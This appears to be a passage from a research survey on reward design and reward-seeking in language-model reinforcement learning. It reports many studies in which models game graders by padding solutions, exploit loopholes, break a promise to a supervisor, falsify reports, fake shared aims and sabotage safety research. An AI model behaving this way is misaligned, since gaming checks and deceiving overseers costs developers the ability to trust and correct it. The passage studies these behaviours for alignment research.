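
If all 16 answers are wrong, they all have the same accuracy reward, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the question. The chance of at least one correct answer depends on how often the model succeeds:

| Chance of solving the question in one attempt | Chance of at least one success in 16 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
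| 15.6% | 93% |

A model that solves a question once in a thousand attempts almost never gets a useful signal, so a reward for partial progress could help it a lot. But a model that starts with R1-Zero's initial accuracy on the AIME gets a signal from nearly every question of that difficulty. This is the simplest form of the mechanism behind Sorg's inference. The exception, as in the Othello experiment, is that rewards for partial progress become useful again if developers move on to questions that the stronger model can hardly ever solve.

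The same formula can give auxiliary terms more influence once a model is very good. Suppose the model writes four answers, two right and two wrong, and accuracy is the only reward. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Now suppose all four answers are right, but two are entirely in the target language and two are only 96% in it. The language rewards are 1, 1, 0.96 and 0.96. The formula divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are the same as before, and a small difference in language has as much effect as the difference between right and wrong answers.

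This is harmless if the term rewards something the designer wants. But if the model can exploit the term, the term's influence grows just as the accuracy reward stops providing a training signal. The effect depends on the algorithm. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that subtracts the group average without dividing, so the same difference in language would produce advantages of only 0.02 and −0.02.

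### When models pad their solutions

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) directly tests whether adding step rewards improves on rewarding correct answers alone. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and measured its accuracy on the MATH benchmark.

| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH |
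|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.90% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
| Correct answer and a learned score for the whole solution | 30.57% |
| Correct answer and raw step scores | 11.16% after one pass through the data |
| Correct answer and normalised step scores | 29.66% after two passes, 12.36% after five |
| Correct answer and bounded step scores | 31.44% |

The learned score for the whole solution made no difference, presumably because it only estimated what the answer checker already determined. The raw step scores did serious damage, as the model learned to add large numbers of short, empty steps, some only a single word or an emoji. In one example, the process reward model scored steps containing little more than "ready" or "nothing" at 0.12 and 0.13, and the whole solution totaled more than 146. In the main experiments a correct answer scored 5, so about 40 empty steps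 at that rate would have scored as much.

Padding increased the reward because of how the researchers built the process reward model. To label a step, they had a language model complete the solution eight times from that point, and counted the step as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. The score therefore estimates whether the solution can still succeed, which is close to what reinforcement learning calls the value of a state. Giving this score as a reward at every step repeats the mistake in the three-state example of Marklund and colleagues, where the agent stayed in a valuable state to keep collecting its value.

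The normalised scores show that the step rewards helped early in the run but did harm later. After two passes through the data, the model was nearly as accurate as one trained on correct answers alone. After five, it had lost more than half of that accuracy, although the extra training had made it better at collecting step rewards.

Gao, Xu and colleagues fixed the problem by limiting how much a solution can collect. One of their two methods subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so a bad step costs something but an extra step can never earn anything. The other pays the difference between neighbouring scores. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores of successive steps, and the last step gets no score of its own, the total is

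(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + … + s₍K−1₎ = s₁

where K is the number of steps. The sum collapses much as it does in potential-based shaping, so padding a solution after its first step adds nothing. Using both methods together gave the best result in the table. They also checked two more familiar remedies, a fixed penalty for each step and an adjustment for length, on artificially padded solutions. Both could still score some padded solutions above the correct one.

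### Optimising for steps without checking the answer

Using step scores alone can fail even more completely. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 2024 AIME problems, with a process reward model as the only reward. They ran the experiment with two widely available process reward models and separately tracked the share of correct answers.

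With a Skywork reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With a Qwen reward model, the reward reached its maximum of 1 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The trained model had stopped attempting the problems and wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step". The Qwen reward model checks for the first wrong step, so it doesn't penalize a solution that makes no claims.

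To find out what the Skywork reward model was rewarding, the researchers rephrased the trained model's solutions without changing their mathematics. On problems from the following year's competition, the average reward rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after, and rephrasing reduced it to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The rest of the gain remained after rephrasing, but it can't all have come from better reasoning, because the trained model still got nearly every training problem wrong.

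Before this experiment, the researchers rephrased ordinary solutions, which hardly changed the scores of either reward model. A developer who ran only that test would have missed the effect of style, because training led the model to unusual phrasings that ordinary solutions do not contain. Tiwari and colleagues therefore recommend testing a reward model by training against it before using it.

The experiment is a stress test and does not reproduce normal practice. The model could solve hardly any of the problems, and it received no extra reward for correct answers. The researchers suggest combining step scores with a check on the outcome.

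Models can also exploit outcome rewards. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the material it was given. Its reward approached 0.9 within about 50 steps. Its score without the loophole peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and reached zero after two. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without a learned reward model, also took shortcuts in Thaman's tests.

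### Where step rewards and exploration still help

The best evidence for step rewards comes from the same experiments by Gao, Xu and colleagues, which tested the bounded version on six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and measured accuracy in three ways. It beat training on correct answers alone in every comparison except one, for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Training took about 256 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips for each smaller model and 1,280 for each larger one, which is substantial but far below the scale of frontier training.

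The step scores helped only slightly, adding 0.86 percentage points for the model in the table. MATH has about 5,000 test problems, so chance could produce a difference that large in any single comparison. That the step scores helped consistently across models is more convincing than any one figure.

The results also fit the idea that better models have less to gain from step scores. Reinforcement learning with the bounded step scores raised the weakest model's accuracy by 6.54 points but the strongest model's by only 0.08, from 83.30% to 83.38%. If training on correct answers alone would not have made the strongest model worse, the step scores contributed at most 0.08 points. However, the strongest model had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so it may have had little left to learn from these problems by any method.

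Language models are now mostly made to explore through the way they generate answers, rather than through the reward. DeepSeek made R1-Zero explore by sampling 16 varied answers to each question, and later reduced the randomness because it made R1 incoherent. Sampling varied answers follows the advice in Sutton and Barto's textbook to put help with exploration somewhere other than the reward. In Çağatan and Zhao's grid puzzles, an explicit bonus for randomness did not solve the problem.

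Liu and colleagues used something closer to an exploration bonus. Their model wrote plans for gaining an advantage under simulated regulations, and any valid plan that beat the best score so far earned an extra 0.5. Whenever the model found a loophole, they added a rule to close it, and plans that broke the new rule earned nothing. The trained 30-billion-parameter model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that real institutions had later closed. The same model without training found 43% when its prompt included the growing list of rules. This comparison doesn't isolate the bonus's effect, because the trained model was also learning from its scores.

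### Staying close to a reference model

Many developers also penalise a model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself, called the reference model. As Wang and colleagues describe the standard method for training on human preferences, the model maximises

reward − β × divergence from the reference model

where the divergence measures how much the probabilities of its answers have changed. The penalty helps keep the model near answers that the reward model can judge reliably.

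The divergence penalty offers little protection when β is small. With β = 0.001, an exploit that adds 0.5 to the reward is worthwhile until the divergence reaches 500. Deng and colleagues used that coefficient, and the penalty did not prevent the collapse.

DeepSeek used the same coefficient but replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. R1-Zero could therefore move far from where it started, and the penalty mainly kept each stretch of training stable. DeepSeek also moved the penalty out of the reward. An older method includes it in the reward for every token (the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time), and DeepSeek points out that this may discourage long answers. That could have held back R1-Zero, which succeeded by writing long solutions.

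### Rubrics for work that no program can check

For open-ended tasks, several research groups now break the designer's wishes into a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. *QUBRIC* (2026) combines general criteria, such as safety, factual accuracy and formatting, with criteria written for each question. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, mixes a rubric with a check on the final answer:

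reward = α × answer score + (1 − α) × rubric score

With α = 0.5, a correct answer that meets half the criteria by weight earns 0.75, and a wrong answer that meets all of them earns 0.5. The rubric can also list pitfalls, and an answer that contains one loses the credit from both parts. Formatting has a separate reward, so this formula has more terms than R1-Zero's.

A rubric is an imperfect proxy because its criteria may leave something out and the grader may apply them badly. In *V-Rubrics* the grader sees the answer and the criterion but not the image, so it relies on the criterion to describe the image correctly. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that medium-sized models often struggle to apply complicated rubrics. The paper addresses this by training the grader with reinforcement learning too, rewarding it for valid formatting and for matching the median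 judgement of several frontier models, and then using it to train the final model.

Larger reward models are not always better graders. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models with between 0.6 and 20 billion parameters on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit the grader. Depending on the model, they preferred the good answer in an average of 68% to 84% of pairs. The largest did worse than a model with about 3 billion parameters on most kinds of exploit. These are scalar reward models, which give each answer one overall score, so the figures may not apply to graders that check a rubric.

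### Three reasons for adding a term

Developers add some reward terms to help a limited learner, others to express part of what the designer wants, and others to limit exploitation of the reward. The number of terms is therefore weak evidence about convergence. The table sorts the main terms by their usual purpose, though one term can serve several.

| Term | Relation to the objective | Main purpose |
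|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | Objective or close proxy | Defines the task |
| Passing tests | Proxy | Defines the task |
| Step scores alongside an answer check | Auxiliary | Helps a limited learner |
| Required format | Auxiliary | Lets a program find the answer and separates it from the reasoning |
| Reasoning in one language | Proxy for readability | Expresses what the designer wants |
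| Penalty for length | Proxy for cost | Expresses what the designer wants |
| Rubric score | Proxy | Expresses what no program can check |
| Closeness to a reference model | Auxiliary | Stabilises learning and limits exploitation |
| Penalty for leaving out the reasoning | Auxiliary | Limits exploitation |

As models become more capable, only the reward terms that help a limited learner should disappear. The clearest candidate is step scores, which DeepSeek did not use. They give partial credit for promising steps, and a model learns little from that once it often finds correct solutions by itself.

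DeepSeek had a different reason for keeping the language reward despite the lower coding score: people prefer readable reasoning. The coding benchmark doesn't measure readability, so the lower score doesn't mean that the reward failed. The reward would still have a purpose in a stronger model, since the 7-billion-parameter model began mixing languages when nothing in its reward discouraged this. Future models might keep to one language without any incentive, but that would depend on their habits, not their skill at mathematics.

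R1's reward formula had no term for length, and DeepSeek acknowledges that the model sometimes reasons too long about simple questions. A designer who pays for every word may also want a length penalty, however capable the model is. But the penalty needs care. In the test-writing experiment of Farquhar and colleagues, the model's incentive to make the tests trivial came from a small penalty on long programs.

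Designers may have to keep adding reward terms to limit exploitation. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, subtracts 0.6 when the final response contains no reasoning, because a model might otherwise omit its reasoning as a shortcut to meeting the safety criteria. A model could still avoid this penalty by writing a few meaningless sentences, unless the rubric also penalizes that.

Liu and colleagues found that larger penalties and restrictions on training slowed their model's search for loopholes but did not stop it. When they closed one loophole, the model often moved to a subtler one. Their set-up partly guarantees this shift, since a closed loophole earned the model no reward. Still, the set-up resembles what happens when a developer patches each exploit it finds and continues training.

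Developers can also limit exploitation without adding to the reward. Deng and colleagues trained their model briefly on clean examples and recorded the main directions in which its parameters changed. They then restricted reinforcement learning to those directions. When they allowed five directions, the model scored 0.529 without the loophole after two passes through the data, compared with zero after ordinary training. This was a preliminary study of one small model, and the method needs examples known to be clean.

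A developer could test which purpose a reward term serves by training models of several sizes with and without it. If the term mainly helps a limited learner, its benefit should shrink as the models improve on a fixed set of tasks. If it expresses a preference, removing it should make models of every size satisfy that preference less well, unless they have come to behave that way anyway. If it limits exploitation, removing it could do more harm in larger models.

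### What closed laboratories do not disclose

The companies behind the leading closed models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do not publish comparable accounts of their rewards. Outsiders don't know which terms the rewards contain, how each is weighted, which graders assign the scores or how long training continues against each grader. They also don't know how often the companies find and patch exploits, or what happens to a model when its developer removes a term.

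The move towards outcome rewards is visible mainly among open-weight developers and academic groups. A closed lab may have found a way to make step rewards work at a much larger scale, or may rely on outcome checks even more heavily than DeepSeek did. The published comparisons can't settle this, because most use models with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

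## Do trained models pursue the task or the grader's approval?

Even if a company published every term of its rewards, outsiders wouldn't know what its models had learned to pursue. In Sorg's formula, the designer installs a reward in the agent, and the agent tries to maximise it. When a language model is trained, the training algorithm instead uses the reward to adjust the network, making some answers more likely and others less likely. This strengthens whatever in the network produced the rewarded answers, which may or may not include an aim of earning reward.

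### Different aims, same reward

Suppose developers reward a model when its programs pass a set of tests. The model might learn the task itself, working out what the user needs and writing a program that does it. It might only learn habits that tend to produce passing programs, such as handling empty inputs first. Or it might learn to guess what the tests check and write programs that satisfy those checks. All three can lead to the same programs and the same reward as long as the tests accept exactly the programs that users want.

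A habit doesn't require any idea of reward. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) uses the term "cognitive pattern" for a computation inside an AI that influences its actions, such as one that makes a robot grab rubbish whenever its vision system detects some near the centre of its view. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

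Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A belief here is whatever makes the model act as though a claim were true. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, and Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of each combination:

| | Behaves as intended | Earns reward in an unintended way |
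|---|---|---|
| Considers what the grader rewards | Decides not to store the tests' answers, because a grader might notice | Stores the tests' answers, because it expects more reward |
| Doesn't consider the grader | Solves the problem without thinking about reward | A boat in a racing game spins in circles collecting points |

A model that behaves well only to win a grader's approval looks the same in training as one that pursues the task itself, but the difference matters once the grader is absent or wrong.

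### How a trait can spread without a reward for it

Training can make a trait more common even if the reward formula doesn't mention it. *Trait Hitchhiking* applies the Price equation, which biologists use to track how evolution changes the average of a trait in a population. In its simplest form, which ignores changes in the trait between generations, the equation is

change in average trait = covariance(trait, success) / average success

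The covariance is positive if individuals with the trait tend to succeed more than others. For a model, the individuals are its answers, and an answer's success is how strongly training reinforces it.

Suppose a model writes 16 answers, and 8 of them involve reasoning about the grader. Of those 8, 6 pass the tests, compared with 4 of the other 8. If training kept only the 10 passing answers, the share involving such reasoning would rise from 50% to 60%. The equation gives the same increase, since the covariance (0.0625) divided by average success (0.625) is 0.1.

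*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this first on a small artificial policy trained with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used. The reward depended on each action's quality, and the researchers gave some actions a trait that correlated with quality but had no effect on reward. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, and the equation closely matched both changes. The trait couldn't spread if no action had it.

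The result of training with rewards also depends on how the model behaves beforehand. A language model's pretraining text includes a great deal about exams and grading, so the model probably produces some answers that take the grader into account before it receives any reward.

### Why varied training may favour general strategies

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations including OpenAI and Anthropic, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that starts from how often a model shows a trait and measures the training pressures that raise or lower that rate. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

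Training in many environments could favor a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards over habits that each work in only one environment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each training step adds 2 points to the strength of the current environment's habit and 1 point to the general strategy. Each habit starts at 1,000 points and the general strategy at zero. After 10,000 steps in one environment, the habit has 21,000 points and the general strategy has 10,000. If the same 10,000 steps are split evenly across 100 environments, each habit gets only 100 steps and ends with 1,200 points. The general strategy gains from every step, so it still reaches 10,000 and is stronger than the habit in every environment.

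In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough extra variety in training can likewise make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out rarer. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each time the starting probability of reward-seeking falls by a given factor, variety has to rise by a roughly fixed factor to compensate.

However, doing what the user asks also works in every environment, so variety alone is no reason to expect a model to pursue the grader's approval instead of the task. Pursuing approval earns more reward only where the grader's scores don't match how well the task was done.

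Even a small disagreement between the grader and the task could be enough to train a model to pursue approval. Suppose a model pursues approval in 1 of every 1,000 answers and the task in the rest, and each round of training copies only the answers that earn reward. If the grader is wrong about 2% of problems, answers that pursue approval always earn reward, while answers that pursue the task earn it 98% of the time. The two kinds of answer become equally common after about 340 rounds. If the grader is wrong about 0.2% of problems, this takes about 3,450 rounds. The calculation probably overstates the speed, because it assumes that the model can always predict what the grader will reward and can't learn the flawed problems as isolated exceptions.

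Other motivations would do just as well in training as reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of such motivations, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

### Teaching a model false facts about its grader

To find out whether a model pursues the task or the grader's approval, researchers have to make the two conflict. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is an unreliable way to do this because a capable model may recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues report one case in which a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

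They therefore trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, that presented false preferences as facts. In one version of the documents, the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and users preferred loops. Another version reversed these preferences. The documents described only these preferences, not how AI models behaved, so the trained models had no behaviour to copy.

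Teaching a model only the grader's preference failed in preliminary tests because the model often assumed that others shared it, so it might have written list comprehensions to please its users rather than the grader. Giving the grader and the users opposite preferences rules out this explanation.

The researchers measured how often each version used a given style and calculated

gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers the style) − logit(rate when the grader prefers the alternative)

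where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The logarithm keeps the measure from understating changes in styles that a model already uses almost always or almost never.

They applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three choices of coding style and four sources of preference: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and invented European Union laws. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 separate versions and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

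On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew during the run, whichever other source opposed it. When the documents set two of the other sources against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints simply absorbed the documents better, which should have widened every gap. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less consistent on longer programming exercises and on tasks that included a moral dilemma.

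### Keeping a promise when the grader prefers success

In a second experiment, the documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise in about 300 attempts per condition, and the gap calculated from those rates.

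| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Before training on the documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, apparently behaving as though finishing was what counted. Documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing therefore changed little, but documents saying that it rewarded honesty made the model keep its promise in most cases. A developer who saw only the 9% figure might conclude that the model was honest, although its honesty depended on what it had been taught the grader rewarded.

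A separate test, in which the model had to falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences, showed the same pattern. The grader's supposed preference strongly affected the late checkpoint's behaviour but only slightly affected the early checkpoint's.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known aims. They trained three copies of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in nearly every comparison, but on three of the four sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The original model already favored the grader, and the researchers suspect that their training hadn't fully overcome this.

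They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained until they cheated by editing the test files. On short Python problems, the average gap between how often gpt-oss-120b used list comprehensions when the grader preferred them and when it didn't rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models seem to have learned something broader than that one way of cheating. The two models responded very differently to training that rewarded cheating, which is a reason not to expect one model's results to hold for others.

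### What one training run can establish

The evidence that reward-seeking rises during training comes from a single run of one family of models. The later o3 checkpoints had received more training and were presumably also more capable, so we can't tell from this run whether the training or the added capability caused the change. Most of the tasks were short, and none of the checkpoints had received the safety training that companies normally give a model before release. Training on the false documents could also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend.

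*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), the one attempt to repeat the result on a different model, found no such effect. It used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Such training therefore doesn't always have a measurable effect, but the reason for the different result is unclear. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow, or the model may have had too little information about graders. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find documents and training settings that worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could reflect a poor set-up.

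Other evidence suggests that the effect isn't unique to o3. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell. This is better evidence than awareness alone, because it shows that the representation affected the model's behaviour.

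Researchers differ on how consistently current models seek reward. Meinke, who supervised the o3 research, thinks they do so fairly consistently. He cites an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and argues that training can't have directly rewarded that action. A general habit of getting around obstacles could also explain the hack. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models as routinely taking unintended actions to score well, but calls this misalignment "still somewhat incoherent".

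### When cheating on code spreads to other behaviour

Reward hacking can also change how a model behaves on tasks unrelated to the original reward. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about how to exploit graders, then trained it on programming environments from the company's production training that they knew were exploitable.

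Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in other tests. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with people who had harmful goals and sometimes tried to sabotage safety research. Training had not rewarded any of this. Safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but much of the bad behaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

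Preventing the cheating also kept misbehaviour from spreading to other situations, and more varied safety training helped. A third remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable. The model still cheated, but this no longer led to much misbehaviour elsewhere. Permission probably helps because a model that cheats against instructions also learns to defy its developers.

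The reward was the same with and without this instruction, so the reward formula alone did not determine what the model learned. Sorg's designer looks for a better reward for a given agent, whereas Anthropic's researchers got a better result by changing the text around the task. Højmark and colleagues regard inoculation prompting as only a partial solution, because later research found that it can still lead to undesirable behaviour in other situations.

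### What follows for reward design

A reward-seeker comes closest, of the models described here, to the agent in Sorg's formula, because it pursues whatever the reward favours. This would cause no problem if the grader were always present and measured the designer's objective perfectly, but in practice a reward-seeker may exploit a flaw that it never encountered in training. In the o3 experiments, the researchers changed the models' behaviour with documents alone, without rewarding the new behaviour.

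Small errors in the reward matter more when a model pursues the grader's approval. Suppose a test suite grades 100 of 10,000 problems incorrectly, and training has rewarded a model for exploiting 10 of those errors. A model that has learned only those specific tricks may misbehave on problems that resemble the 10. One that pursues approval will try to exploit every flaw it recognises, and it will recognise more as it becomes more capable. A model that has learned the task may do what the user wants even where the tests are wrong, although further training on those tests would make it less likely to do so.

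For the same reason, replacing auxiliary rewards with a reward for results has limited benefits. Without step scores, a model can no longer earn reward by padding its solutions, but it can still exploit mistakes in the check on the final answer. The benefit therefore depends on how closely that check measures the objective, even if a strong model no longer needs hints about how to reach the answer.

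Penalising each exploit that developers find may not solve the problem either. A model that has learned the task would have no reason to look for another exploit, but a reward-seeker might learn only which exploits the grader can detect. Adding training problems where the old grader was wrong has the same weakness, because developers need a better grader to reward the right answers, and a reward-seeker can pursue that grader's approval instead.

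Developers can look for reward-seeking while a model is still in training. Højmark and colleagues suggest repeating their measurement during a run, since a sudden shift towards seeking the grader's approval could mean that the reward has begun to favour behaviour the model recognises as unintended. Developers could then correct the grader before training reinforces that behaviour further.
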